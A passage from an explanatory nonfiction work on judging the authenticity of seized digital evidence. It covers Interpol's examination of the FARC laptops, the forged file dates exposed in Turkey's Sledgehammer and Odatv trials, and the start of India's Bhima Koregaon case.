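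The archive overlaps with the laptop papers and describes the same programme. How strongly this supports the papers' authenticity depends on where they came from. If Porter is right about Israel, the two collections could match because the same service was behind both. If an Iranian businessman collected the papers, the archive is a second and largely separate route to the same Iranian files, and the match is good evidence that the papers are authentic. The archive's size is also some evidence that it is genuine, because every additional page gives a forger another chance to contradict the rest. But someone could still have added a few false pages to a genuine collection.

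In August and September 2020, IAEA inspectors took samples at two places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites and that press reports connected with the archive. Laboratories found particles of processed uranium in samples from both. In May 2025 the agency concluded that these two sites and a third had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Israel could have forged a document about a building, but contaminating the site and relying on inspectors to find the traces would have been much harder. The particles support the claim that Iran had handled uranium at the two sites, but they cannot authenticate the archive's documents on other subjects, such as warhead design.

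## The FARC computers and Interpol's examination, 2008 to 2011

Israel let outsiders see only a selection of what its agents took from Tehran. Ten years earlier, Colombia had given Interpol, the international police organisation, all the computers and disks it seized in a disputed raid. Interpol's examiners could therefore test the devices as well as the documents on them. But they didn't receive the devices until nine days after the raid, and nobody had made a forensic image in the first two days after the seizure.

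### The raid and the accusations

In the early hours of 1 March 2008, Colombian forces bombed and then raided a camp 1.9 kilometres inside Ecuador. The camp belonged to the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing guerrilla army that Colombia, the United States, the European Union and Interpol classed as terrorist. The attack killed Luis Edgar Devia Silva, known as Raúl Reyes, the group's chief negotiator and a member of its seven-person secretariat. It also killed 25 other people, including Mexican students (Vieira, 2008, *Interpol Notes Improper Initial Handling of FARC Laptops*).

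A police major who took part said the troops found two boxes containing three laptops and other items, according to his statement in a law thesis by Name Gómez (2016), *El valor probatorio del material recaudado durante la 'Operación Fénix'*. One group took the devices and two bodies back to Colombia, while a police unit stayed to film the scene and left the remaining evidence for the Ecuadorian authorities. Besides the laptops, the Colombians had two external hard disks and three USB sticks.

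The accusations began almost at once, when the head of Colombia's national police, Óscar Naranjo, said on 2 March that the documents implied "an armed alliance between the FARC and the Venezuelan government". The police's forensic specialists did not receive the devices until the next day, so other officers must already have been reading the documents.

Over the following weeks, officials leaked emails that FARC commanders had supposedly sent to Reyes. Transcripts that officials showed to reporters described Venezuelan offers of money, missiles, places to rest and the use of the port of Maracaibo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interpol data analysis bolsters Colombia claim*. The transcripts did not indicate that Venezuela had delivered any weapons or money. Colombia also alleged that the files showed ties between the FARC and the government of Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa.

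Adam Isacson, a Colombia specialist at a Washington research centre, pointed out to Vieira that the documents were all messages between guerrilla leaders. They included accounts of meetings with Venezuelan officials, but nothing the Venezuelans had written. A commander might have exaggerated a minister's promise to impress his superiors.

### The terms of the examination

On 4 March, Colombia asked for Interpol's help in finding out whether anyone had created, changed or deleted user files since the seizure. User files are the documents, pictures and spreadsheets that people save, unlike system files, which the operating system and other programs write for their own use. Two days later, the head of Colombia's security department also asked Interpol to establish the "origin" of the information.

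Interpol (2008) limited its *Forensic Report on FARC Computers and Hardware Seized by Colombia* to what data the devices held, whether anyone had changed user files on or after 1 March, and whether the Colombian authorities had followed accepted principles for handling electronic evidence. Its examiners did not assess whether the files were accurate, where their content came from or how any country interpreted them.

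Interpol borrowed one expert from the Australian police and one from the Singaporean police, and both reported to Interpol instead of their own governments. Interpol chose them partly because neither read Spanish, so the content could not influence them. But they also could not notice the kind of mistake that exposed the Niger letters as forgeries, such as an official with the wrong title.

The agreement between Interpol and Colombia made the results Colombia's property and required the two to consult each other on publicity. Colombia received a classified technical report with copies of all the user files, and the public got a shorter version.

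### Making and searching the images

The Colombian police's forensic unit handed the devices to the examiners in Bogotá on 10 March. The examiners photographed each one, noted its serial number and imaged it with their own equipment. They compared the hashes of the originals and the images, which matched. They made a second set of images, sealed one set in an evidence safe and used the other for their analysis. They returned the devices on 12 March.

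There was too much data to examine in Bogotá, so two Colombian police officers took image disks to the experts' home countries by diplomatic pouch. Colombia was a party to the dispute, but if anyone had changed the data on the way, the disks would no longer have matched the hashes from Bogotá. Each expert examined four devices, and they finished on 9 May.

The devices held 609.6 gigabytes of data. Interpol calculated that this would equal 39.5 million pages of text, which would take over 1,000 years to read at 100 pages a day. The devices actually held 37,872 written documents, along with 210,888 images, 22,481 web pages and 10,537 sound and video files.

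Of these files, 983 were encrypted. The experts opened them by running ten linked computers day and night for two weeks, according to Interpol's press release of 15 May 2008. The decryption gave Colombia more to read, but Interpol did not publish the files' contents or say whether they included any of the leaked emails, so it did not help outsiders judge authenticity.

Colombian officials also gave the examiners 18 printed documents marked "ULTRA SECRETO" and asked them to find these on the images and check for changes. They supplied another 41 documents on a disk and asked only where copies appeared. Interpol put the results in the classified report and told the public only that all its classified findings were consistent with the published ones. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the transcripts in the newspapers matched files on the devices.

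### What changed between 1 and 3 March

Colombia told the examiners that an officer in its anti-terrorist unit had opened all eight devices directly. According to the Colombian timeline, the seizure was over by about 7:50 on 1 March, and the forensic unit received the devices at 11:45 on 3 March, almost 52 hours later. In between, someone had used the laptops and connected the disks and sticks to a computer without a write blocker, and nobody had made an image of the devices first.

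Interpol counted the effects on each device:

| Device | System files created | System and user files accessed | System files modified | System files deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop 26 | 273 | 373 | 786 | 488 |
| Laptop 27 | 589 | 640 | 552 | 259 |
| Laptop 28 | 1,479 | 1,703 | 5,240 | 103 |
| External disk 30 | 1,632 | 11,579 | 532 | 948 |
| External disk 31 | 3,832 | 13,366 | 2,237 | 1,049 |
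| USB stick 32 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| USB stick 33 | 54 | 168 | 28 | 52 |
| USB stick 34 | 1 | 60 | 1 | none listed |
| Total | 7,868 | 27,901 | 9,381 | 2,905 |

The four totals add up to 48,055, but a count this large is not in itself a sign of large-scale tampering. Well over half of it consists of files that a person or a program only opened, which changes the date of last access but not the content. All the rest are system files, including many that Windows writes whenever it starts up or shuts down and the temporary backup copies that Microsoft Word makes each time a user opens a document. User files appear only in the column for access.

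Interpol could find both that the early handling broke accepted principles and that no user file had changed, because the principles cover what an officer does, whether or not any harm results. The officer should have had the devices imaged before looking at anything.

Skipping the image still made verification harder, because the examiners had no hashes from the camp to compare against and had to work backwards from dates and other traces on the devices. Interpol warned that direct access "may complicate validating this evidence" in court, because the police then have to prove that it did no damage. Its secretary general, Ronald Noble, was sympathetic to the officers, and said that anti-terrorist units everywhere tend to look at evidence right away in the hope of preventing the next attack.

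Interpol's wording also became stronger in the course of the report. Its formal finding was that it "found no evidence" that any user file had been created, modified or deleted since the seizure. By the end of the same chapter, the experts concluded that nobody had done any of these things. That conclusion follows from the finding only if tampering would have left traces that the examiners would have found. Outsiders can't easily assess this, because Interpol declined to name the forensic tools it had used to reconstruct those two days.

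### Files with dates in the future

Some files had dates in the future. Laptop 28 contained a file with a creation date of 17 August 2009, more than 17 months after the raid. External disk 30 had 668 files with creation dates between 7 March and 26 August 2009, and 31 with modification dates between June and August 2009. All of these were music, video or images. External disk 31 had 2,110 files with creation dates in 2009, and 1,434 with modification dates between 5 April 2009 and 16 October 2010.

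Interpol concluded that all these files were older than the raid and came from one or more devices with the wrong time settings. Either someone had saved them while the disks were connected to such a device, or someone had copied them later with the wrong dates intact. This is plausible, since wrong clocks are common and a forger would be unlikely to pick a date in the future. However, Interpol based its conclusion on "characteristics" of the files that it did not describe publicly. It advised Colombia not to rely on the dates.

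These files also slightly support the critics' case. They show that a wrong clock had put false dates on thousands of files in Reyes's own collection. If those dates had fallen in 2007, the dates alone would not have revealed the error. Someone who set a clock back on 2 March could have given a new document a date from before the raid.

### The objections from Ecuador

In ALAI's *More Doubts on Interpol's Laptop Findings*, the journalist Daniel Denvir reported on a press conference by three information technology professors from Ecuador's Polytechnic University, led by Carlos Montenegro. The professors showed reporters how easily anyone can change a document's dates. They said such changes leave traces only on the original drives, while Interpol had studied only images of user files that Colombia had handed over. They argued that, for 1 to 3 March, Interpol was trusting Colombia's sincerity.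 They asked Interpol to release copies of the disks so that independent analysts could investigate.

The professors were wrong about the images. Interpol's examiners had the original devices for two days and made the images themselves. The images included the system files and any traces in them.

They were right that dates are easy to forge, but how much this matters depends on the device. The examiners studied the system files and checked the clocks of all three laptops, so a forger would have needed some skill to hide a clock change. The external disks and USB sticks are more of a problem because files on them usually get their dates from whatever computer they are connected to, and someone had connected all five to a computer before 3 March. If that computer's clock was wrong, the best evidence would be on the computer itself, which Interpol did not identify in its public report. There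 is no sign that anyone used it to plant a file, but the published findings do not rule this out as firmly as Interpol suggested.

On 10 June 2008, Ecuador's foreign ministry suggested that Interpol had not established whether the devices came from the FARC camp or belonged to Reyes. It also said there was no evidence that the user files had not been altered. Interpol replied testily on 13 June that it had requested and received the custody documents, along with a classified oral briefing, and was satisfied that the devices were Reyes's and came from the camp. It said its experts had ruled out tampering, including between 1 and 3 March, and that if nobody had altered a file, there would be no evidence of alteration to find.

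That last argument is correct, but an alteration that left no traces would look the same. The custody documents and the briefing also came from Colombia, so they could not settle a dispute about Colombia's honesty. Interpol had a little support from the devices themselves, which contained a photograph of Reyes working on a laptop. The photograph makes it more likely that the devices were his, but it cannot authenticate any particular email.

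The size of the archive supports Interpol's view. Nobody could have written 37,872 coherent documents in 52 hours. But adding three or four would have been much easier, especially for someone who had prepared them before the raid. Dismissing the whole archive as a fake would therefore be unreasonable, but an accusation that depends on a single letter needs other evidence.

Interpol agreed with its critics that a file accusing someone does not make the accusation true, and said the accused could have cited its report in their own defence. The professors wanted the disks released, which would have let others repeat the tests, but Interpol left it to Colombia to decide what to declassify.

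### The diplomatic effects

By then the raid had caused the region's worst crisis in years. Ecuador had broken off diplomatic relations with Colombia, and both Ecuador and Venezuela had sent troops to their borders with Colombia. A summit in March eased the tension, but Colombia and Ecuador had not restored relations by mid-May. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, called Interpol's presentation a "clown show".

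The Bush administration was considering whether to add Venezuela to its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Colombian government opposed this, partly because it could endanger trade worth $5.6 billion a year. So Colombia wanted other governments to believe the files without acting on them too forcefully. José Miguel Insulza, the head of the Organization of American States, had publicly supported Interpol's examination, but he told a US congressional subcommittee in April that there was "no evidence" linking Venezuela to the guerrillas.

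Many people read Interpol's finding about integrity as confirmation of the accusations. A Fox News blog used the headline "Interpol: Chavez Supports Terrorists", according to ALAI. The US Embassy in Bogotá was more careful but still overstated the result in the title of a confidential cable, *GOC Pleased with Interpol Confirmation of Authenticity of FARC-Reyes Computers* (2008). In the cable, Colombia's vice minister of defence, Sergio Jaramillo, said the government's targeted leaks had worked well. The next steps were to brief more countries and begin prosecutions in Colombia, probably by the end of May.

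### The archive in print

Several months after the raid, Colombia's defence ministry invited the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) to analyse the material. The institute published its analysis as *The FARC Files* (2011), a 240-page book with a CD-ROM. Alsema (2011) reported in *Think tank to release Reyes files* that the institute had announced it would release unedited files from the computers.

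The IISS found that Venezuela had let the FARC operate on its territory, paid for the group's office in Caracas and helped its members through the Venezuelan intelligence service, according to *FARC Files Reveal Guerrilla Group's Ties to Chávez and Correa Governments* (Hayman, 2011). Venezuelan intelligence had also asked the guerrillas to serve as a kind of shadow militia and to carry out assassinations, but the institute found no evidence that Chávez knew of the assassination requests or that the FARC acted on them. It described the relationship as often cooperative but sometimes duplicitous. The institute also implicated Correa in seeking FARC money, according to *Venezuela, Ecuador heavily implicated in new study of FARC files* (Heyden, 2011).

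The book improved on the leaks. Analysts who read Spanish had studied the letters in context and reported findings that did not fit a simple story of alliance. Other researchers could compare the institute's conclusions with the published files. But the institute worked from material that the Colombian authorities had supplied, so it could not independently confirm where that material came from. It also could do little to answer Isacson's objection, since even a thorough study of the archive mostly shows what the guerrillas told each other.

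### The Supreme Court's ruling

Eight days after the book came out, on 18 May 2011, Colombia's Supreme Court refused to accept the files as evidence against Wilson Borja, a former left-wing congressman whom prosecutors suspected of links to the FARC. It rejected an appeal on 1 August and explained its reasons again on 9 August, when it closed a similar inquiry into a senator, Alexánder López Maya. In that decision, the Corte Suprema de Justicia (2011) gave these reasons:

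- The armed forces had acted as judicial police, who collect evidence for the courts, without having the legal powers to do so.
- Colombian officials have no authority to gather evidence abroad without the other country's consent, and nobody had asked Ecuador.
- The two countries had a treaty on cooperation in criminal cases, which Colombia had made law in 1999, and the operation ignored it.
- Article 29 of the constitution makes any evidence obtained in violation of due process void, so the court had to exclude the files.

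None of these reasons concerns altered data, so the ruling is compatible with Interpol's findings and is not proof that Colombia tampered with the files. The court also had doubts about authenticity. Colombia Reports noted that the files the government had presented as emails were Word documents with no indication of sender or recipient. Without that information, investigators could not easily look for matching copies on a mail server.

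Colombia's inspector general appealed, making three main arguments. First, the treaty was meant for ordinary police work in peacetime, not for a military operation against terrorists. Second, the soldiers had acted as first responders, collecting urgent evidence while in danger of attack. Third, in 2009 the court had closed a case against another senator, Gloria Inés Ramírez, without questioning the legality of the same files. The court replied that the treaty made no exception for any type of crime, that first responders' powers stop at the border, and that the court's own silence in the Ramírez case was not a precedent. It also said that a political and military operation could not be reconciled with lawful criminal procedure, because the two differ in nature and purpose. In response to a comparison with the killing of Osama bin Laden, it said there was no indication that anyone had used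 material from that raid in court.

Name Gómez finds the decision questionable. Colombian law lists four grounds for declining to open a criminal case, and unlawful evidence is not one of them. He also thinks the judges contradicted themselves by excluding the files and then analysing their content. He suspects they wanted to condemn the raid. The court's president had denied this in May, saying the judges had never analysed the legality of the operation (Cawley, 2011, *'Reyes' files decision says nothing about legitimacy of military operation*). His denial was harder to maintain after August, when the court discussed at length whether self-defence could justify using force in another country.

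In López Maya's case, at least, the court explained that it examined the content to restore his good name. Police had searched the devices for his name, his nickname and related terms, and had found 11 Word documents and 8 PDFs. Investigators from the prosecutor's office ran their own search and found only five matching files. One document was a chart of all the country's senators. Another contained the minutes of a public hearing that had been broadcast on television. The Alexánder López named in a third was a different person, aged 27, listed among those injured by a bomb. The court concluded that the files would have proved nothing against López Maya even if Colombia had obtained them legally.

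The May ruling formally applied only to Borja, but it threatened up to 15 other cases against politicians, according to Latin America News Dispatch's *Colombian Supreme Court Refuses FARC Files As Evidence* (2011). Prosecutors could still try to prove the same facts with evidence from a separate, lawful source.

### Useful to a government, useless in court

The Colombian government had already benefited considerably from the files by then. Name Gómez writes that information from them led to further military blows against the FARC. This kind of use needs neither a treaty nor a perfect chain of custody, because the air force can send a plane to check whether a camp mentioned in an email exists.

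A Colombian court has to consider how the state obtained the evidence, and a search that produces a successful lead can still be unlawful. Better forensic work would not have saved the prosecutions either. If an officer had hashed every device at the camp, the argument over the first two days would have been much shorter, but the court would still have excluded the files. The files might have been admissible if Ecuador had consented and judicial police had been at the scene, but prosecutors would still have had to show who wrote the unsigned Word documents and that a politician named in one had done something illegal.

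Officials harmed individuals most when they used the files to accuse them publicly, without the practical checks of a military operation or the safeguards of a trial. The inspector general removed Senator Piedad Córdoba from office, and she complained that he had based his decision partly on material from the computers. Borja said the government's accusations had kept him from standing in the 2010 election. After the ruling, he announced he would sue the state.

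## Forged dates in the Turkish coup trials, 2010 to 2017

Wrong clocks had put false dates on thousands of files in Raúl Reyes's collection, apparently by accident. In Turkey, somebody deliberately set clocks back so that files containing plans for a military coup would seem to date from 2002 and 2003. A court convicted more than 300 people in 2012 in a case based on those files. In 2015 another court acquitted all 236 defendants in the retrial.

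### The discs and the hard disk

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf reported that generals had plotted in 2003 to overthrow the new government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's AKP, a party with Islamist roots. The reported plan, called Balyoz, or Sledgehammer, involved bombing mosques, secretly shooting down a Turkish fighter jet to provoke a crisis, and arresting journalists and politicians. An anonymous source had given the files to the reporter Mehmet Baransu, who later gave prosecutors a suitcase containing 2,229 pages, 19 CDs and 10 audio cassettes. *Petition to United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention* (Genser and Fletcher, 2012), which two lawyers wrote on behalf of the detained officers, gives this account.

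The two sides agreed that most of the suitcase's contents were genuine but disputed three CDs. CD 17 held 26 documents containing the core of the plan. CD 11 held 282 files, including the same 26 documents, but about 130 of the 282 also appeared on undisputed discs. CD 16 held 15 navy intelligence documents unrelated to Sledgehammer.

Most of the cassettes were recordings of a military seminar in March 2003, led by General Çetin Doğan, the commander of the First Army. The 162 officers there discussed how they would respond to an imaginary crisis that included an Islamist uprising. Prosecutors called the seminar a covert dress rehearsal for the coup, although nobody on the recordings mentions Sledgehammer.

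In December 2010, after another anonymous tip, prosecutors searched the Gölcük naval base. Under the floorboards of its intelligence unit, they found a near-copy of CD 11 and a detached hard disk with more plans, known in the case as hard disk 5. Police said they found more plans on a flash drive at a retired colonel's home. The case eventually had 365 defendants. In September 2012 the court convicted all but 34 and sentenced Doğan to 20 years in prison. An appeals court upheld 237 of the sentences in October 2013.

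### Why the files looked genuine

The plans were unsigned Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and prosecutors relied on the names and dates in them. *The Plot Against the Generals* (Rodrik, 2014) gives the fullest account of the case, but it is not neutral, because Dani Rodrik, an economist, is married to Doğan's daughter Pınar. He describes how the main plan first appeared to an examiner. Its text was dated December 2002, and its metadata gave the same month as the last-saved date and Doğan's chief of staff as the author. It used the Arial font and the Word 97 format, both common in 2003. The CD appeared to have been burned in a single session in March 2003.

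Mark Spencer, whose firm Arsenal Consulting examined the discs for the defence, recalled in the forum thread *forged digital forensics report* that even the version of the CD-burning software was consistent with the discs' forged dates.

The matching details look like half a dozen separate pieces of evidence, but one person could have produced all of them in an afternoon. Setting a computer's clock back to December 2002 would produce the file dates, and the author's name is whatever the user types in. Holger Morgenstern, a German computer expert hired by a defence lawyer, observed that a CD's date can be faked the same way (Morgenstern, 2012, *Stellungnahme im Vorgang „Balyoz Case“ (Türkei)*). The matching dates therefore corroborated one another about as little as Curveball's 100 reports, which all came from one man.

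The main lesson of the case is that consistent metadata is weak evidence when one party could have written all of it, though inconsistencies can still expose a careless forger. Daniel (2012), in *Key Evidence in Major Turkish Trial Blown to Pieces by Chelsea Company*, quotes Spencer as saying that the consistency of this forgery surprised him.

The real military papers in the suitcase also made the files more credible. The discovery at Gölcük showed only that the disk was under the floor when prosecutors looked, not who had put it there or when, but it seemed to supply the chain of custody that the first CDs lacked. In 2010, experts from TÜBİTAK, Turkey's scientific research council, had also produced reports on the CDs that, according to Rodrik, seemed to authenticate them.

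Many people readily believed the story because the Turkish military had a long record of removing governments. One of Taraf's editors later said the plans were too detailed to be fake, but a forger with access to real military papers could supply plenty of detail.

### Names from the future

Within days of the first story, readers noticed organisations in the files that had not existed in 2003. Pınar Doğan found dozens of such errors using Google. Genser and Fletcher list these among others:

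| Named in the files | Date on the file | When it began or took that name |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye Gençlik Birliği, a nationalist youth group | December 2002 | 2006 |
| CC-Mar Naples, a NATO naval command | January and February 2003 | July 2004 |
| Medical Park Sultangazi, a hospital | February 2003 | July 2008 |
| Yeni Recordati, a drug company | February 2003 | July 2009 |

Another file dated February 2003 named employees of ASELSAN, a defence company. ASELSAN told the prosecutors that three of them had not joined until 2007. Genser and Fletcher complain that the prosecutors left some of their correspondence with institutions out of the case file, supposedly to protect private information. They say several of the letters contained no such information.

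An anachronism is strong evidence of a false date when nobody could have guessed the later fact. A general in 2002 couldn't have known that the Italian firm Recordati would buy the Turkish drug company Yeni İlaç and rename it. The main plan also criticised the government for clamping down on the media and amending the constitution, which the government did only years later. This passage is weaker evidence, because a hostile general in 2002 might have predicted those actions.

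The latest anachronism in a file also sets the earliest date somebody could have finished it. If the company took its new name in July 2009, somebody finished the document containing that name less than seven months before Taraf published its story.

### Office 2007 in files from 2003

At first, the defence had to look for anachronisms in the text because the court did not give it forensic images of the CDs until November 2011. Rodrik then contacted Arsenal through an acquaintance. Lodrina Cherne, one of the firm's examiners, told Bostonia, Boston University's alumni magazine, that the evidence initially looked damning. The documents seemed to come from a version of Word in use in 2003.

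The examiners then looked at the raw bytes of the files, which Word does not display. Some contained the name Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft made the default in Office 2007. According to Rodrik, Office 2007 leaves such references in a document even if the user chooses another font and saves the file in an older format. The forgers had apparently written the plans in Office 2007 and saved them in the older format, unaware that the references remained. In one spreadsheet, they had left the visible text in Calibri.

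To establish when these traces could first have appeared, Cherne then spent weeks finding knowledgeable people at Microsoft and testing the versions of Office available in 2003. Morgenstern dated Calibri's creation to 2004 and its release to 2005, with general use from late 2006. Some files also contained references to XML, a way of structuring data, and these included web domains that nobody had registered before October 2005.

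Arsenal reported in March 2012 that someone had forged dates connected with at least 76 documents on CDs 11 and 17, and that neither disc could be older than mid-2006. *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (2012), a post on Rodrik and his wife's blog, Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler, quotes the conclusion. By April the count was 80. Daniel reports that nine were PowerPoint files with the XML references and 71 were Word and Excel files that referred to newer fonts such as Calibri.

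One of these files would have been enough to disprove a disc's date, since the discs' records showed that each was burned in one session. It would not have proved that every file on the disc was false, and CD 11 contained many genuine ones. Morgenstern found no such traces on CD 16, but a forger using older software wouldn't have left any.

Morgenstern also checked the hashes of the images, and they matched. But he concluded that hashes taken years later could not establish that the files were authentic documents from 2002 and 2003.

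### The prosecution's answers

Supporters of the prosecution argued that the plotters had updated their plans in later years. But updating a file normally changes its last-saved date, and these files and the CDs still had dates from 2002 and 2003. Someone would have had to update the plans and then backdate everything, for no obvious reason.

The judges instead wrote that, according to "open sources", opening a document from 2003 in Office 2007 would make it look as if the newer program had produced it. This doesn't reconcile the files with the discs' claimed date of 2003, because opening a file from a finished CD does not rewrite the CD. If someone had saved the file in Office 2007 before burning it, the CD could not be from 2003.

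The judges' theory might still explain a reference to Calibri in an old document that someone had innocently resaved and copied to a new disc, but it can't explain the name Yeni Recordati. The two kinds of anachronism are therefore more convincing together than either is alone.

Others said the seminar was incriminating enough without the files. Rodrik concedes that parts of it were improper. Some officers used the names of real AKP politicians, and Doğan seems to have thought that the imaginary uprising might one day happen. But 313 of the 365 defendants had not attended the seminar, so their convictions depended on the disputed files.

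### Ordering events without the clock

Hard disk 5 allowed a further test because it contained more than documents. Windows disks usually use a filing system called NTFS, which numbers many of the events on a disk. These numbers normally go up in the order in which events occur, whatever the clock shows. Spencer's *Applying Anchors in Relative Time* describes a method based on them. Examiners can use log entries for each change to the disk, record numbers for new files and the numbered entries in Windows' event logs. An anchor is an event, such as a start-up or the creation of a file, that an examiner can place in the order in which events occurred.

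Suppose the log on the accountant's laptop contains these entries:

| Log number | Event | Date from the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 5010 | Windows starts | 3 June 2024, 08:02 |
| 5240 | Windows shuts down | 3 June 2024, 17:31 |
| 5255 | Letter about the bribe created | 14 February 2023, 10:15 |
| 5270 | Windows starts | 3 June 2024, 20:04 |
| 5290 | Windows shuts down | 3 June 2024, 20:06 |

The letter is dated more than 15 months before anything else in the table, but the numbers indicate that it reached the disk between 17:31 and 20:04 on 3 June. The laptop's own copy of Windows was not running at the time, so another computer, with its clock set to February 2023, must have written the letter to the disk.

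The examiner still has to check that the surrounding dates are right, for example by comparing them with the accountant's working hours or a court order for the search. The table also doesn't identify who connected the disk. A repair technician whose computer had a wrong clock could have left a similar pattern while restoring a backup. To hide the copying, a forger would have to change the log numbers and any other numbered records of the same events, so that they all still increased together.

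Arsenal found this kind of pattern on hard disk 5. Daniel reports that 120 files and folders, including many or all of the incriminating documents, seemed to date from 8 April 2004 but could not have been created before 28 July 2009. Morgenstern's list shows at least two dozen Office documents with the same creation time to the second, 18:35:26 on 8 April 2004. The shared time suggests only that somebody copied them together, and the evidence that the date was false came from the order of events on the disk.

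According to Rodrik, someone at the base last used the disk in July 2009 and then put it in storage. Arsenal thought somebody had most likely connected it later to a computer with its clock set back, copied the files onto the disk and returned it to storage.

The firm found the same method in the Ergenekon case, which began with the discovery of a crate of grenades in Istanbul in 2007. Prosecutors accused hundreds of people of belonging to a secret nationalist network called Ergenekon. Police had taken a hard disk from ÇYDD, a secular educational charity. cdogangercekler (2014), in *Digital Forensics Magazine Article on forgeries in the Sledgehammer and Ergenekon cases*, summarises Spencer's finding that after the disk's own system had shut down, someone connected the disk to a backdated computer and copied documents onto the disk. Rodrik adds that the person then deleted the documents. Police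 could still recover them, and the deletion made it look as if the charity had tried to hide them.

The method depends on logs that may not survive. Windows overwrites old entries, and it does not keep every type of log on every volume by default. Ordinary CDs have no NTFS log, so examiners had to judge CDs 11 and 17 by other traces. Researchers outside Arsenal have since developed related methods. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) uses implicit timing information to build timelines, and *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) uses time anchors to interpret timestamps.

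### Experts working for the defence

Almost everyone who had exposed the forgery by 2012 was on the defendants' side. Rodrik brought in Arsenal, one of Doğan's lawyers commissioned Morgenstern, and the officers' families supported the petition to the UN. Morgenstern had only 14 hours for his examination and read Arsenal's report first, so his agreement with it isn't fully independent.

Some of the defence's claims also went further than the evidence. Morgenstern found a lot of malware on hard disk 5 and noted that it could have downloaded other files without the user noticing. He did not show that it had downloaded any of the coup plans, and the program he found most often mainly stole passwords for online games.

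The findings about Calibri depend much less on trust. Anyone with the images and a suitable program could search the same files for the word. Prosecutors who suspected the defence of altering an image could have compared its hash with that of the original. The court could also have appointed its own expert, but it repeatedly refused. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention included this refusal among the faults it identified when it found the detention of 250 defendants arbitrary, according to Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler's *The detention of Sledgehammer defendants is “arbitrary” says U.N. body* (2013). After refusing, the judges had little reason to discount the reports just because the defence had paid for them.

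The experts did not show who forged the files. Rodrik blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States, who he says had many sympathisers in the police and courts. He bases this on their motive, an air force sergeant's confession, later retracted, to a similar plot, and the support that Gülen's newspapers gave the prosecutions. Arsenal also did not try to determine whether any officers had wanted a coup in 2003.

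### TÜBİTAK's report and the acquittals

Judges in the Poyrazköy case, a separate trial that also had evidence from hard disk 5, agreed to have the disk examined and sent TÜBİTAK 112 questions. The agency's report reached the court on 20 January 2014, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case ‘fabricated,’ expert report says*. The report found that someone had added files to the disk after 28 July 2009 from computers whose clocks were set to an earlier date. Navy and air force experts had already said that someone had altered the disk, but the Sledgehammer court dismissed their reports. On 24 January, that court refused a retrial, saying there were no legal grounds.

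By then, Erdoğan had fallen out with Gülen's movement and was open to new trials, and his chief adviser had hinted at a conspiracy against the military. A government research body might have felt pressure to agree, just as it might have felt pressure to support the prosecution in 2010. But political pressure is a poor explanation for its finding, because Arsenal had reached the same date two years earlier, when most pro-government newspapers still supported the prosecution.

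In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that the trial had been unfair, and the 230 defendants still in prison went free. The retrial began on 3 November. A team of experts again reported that someone had added files to the disk after 28 July 2009 and that the files' dates were wrong, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case fabricated*.

The court acquitted all 236 defendants in late March 2015. In its written reasons it called the digital evidence that Baransu had supplied "definitely fabricated", as the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah reported in *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case ‘definitely fabricated’* (2015). It also noted that the documents lacked original signatures and that nobody could link the printouts directly to the defendants. The judges also thought it illogical that officers would plot against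 a government only four months after its election. This reason was weaker, because the Turkish military had disliked Islamist parties for decades. Prosecutors had meanwhile charged Baransu with fabricating evidence, and he was in custody awaiting trial.

### The Odatv computer

Odatv, a popular Turkish news website, was critical of both the government and Gülen's movement. Police raided it on 14 February 2011 and found documents that seemed to show Ergenekon directing its coverage. Prosecutors charged 14 people, and 11 of them went to prison. Much of the case depended on 11 deleted documents from journalist Barış Pehlivan's office computer.

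Using the same method as for hard disk 5, Spencer showed that the documents were put on Pehlivan's computer while Windows was off, so software on the computer could not have delivered them. Experts for the defence had earlier found malicious software there and concluded that it had delivered the documents, and Rodrik had repeated this in 2014. Windows shut down at 17:58 UTC on 9 February, after a normal working day, and did not start again until 20:09. According to the log numbers, someone put two of the documents on the disk and deleted them between those times. Someone added and deleted the other nine in the same way on the evening of 11 February.

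Spencer concluded that intruders had removed the disk, connected it to another computer and forged the dates. They also added programs that would have let them control Pehlivan's computer remotely, then put the disk back and briefly switched the machine on. The program from the second evening failed to install properly because an earlier one had left a file with the same name.

The earlier experts had been right that the computer was infected, but wrong about what the malware had done. Showing what malware did requires further evidence, such as the traces that later pointed to files being planted remotely in India's Bhima Koregaon case.

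Four of the documents were also on the personal computer of another Odatv journalist, Müyesser Yıldız. Their dates ranged from August to October 2010, but Arsenal Consulting found that someone had created them there on 14 February 2011, the day of the raid.

In June 2015 the firm drew up 17 questions about Pehlivan's computer, and a Turkish court ordered local experts to answer them. On 12 April 2017 an Istanbul court acquitted the 13 surviving defendants, according to Arsenal Consulting's *Turkish Journalists Acquitted After Six Years on Trial* (2017). The fourteenth defendant, former intelligence officer Kaşif Kozinoğlu, had died in custody. Pehlivan had spent 19 months in prison.

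Somebody also forged an expert report. In November 2015, Odatv journalists received a report in Arsenal's name about a hard disk in an unrelated criminal case. Arsenal had not written it and had never heard of the case. The firm saw the report only because someone asked it to comment.

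## Files planted by malware in the Bhima Koregaon case, 2018 to 2026

In India, an intruder planted incriminating letters on activists' computers over the internet for more than a year before the police seized the machines. The people who framed the Turkish journalist Barış Pehlivan, by contrast, had to remove the disk from his office computer. Mark Spencer, whose firm Arsenal had examined the Turkish disks, also studied the Indian computers for the defence.

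### The letters and the sixteen accused

On 1 January 2018, violence broke out near Bhima Koregaon, a village in the Indian state of Maharashtra where Dalits, members of castes once treated as untouchable, had gathered to commemorate a battle. The first complaint accused two Hindu nationalist leaders, and police briefly arrested one of them, according to The Wire, an Indian news website. Police in Pune then developed a theory that the banned Communist Party of India (Maoist) was behind the unrest.

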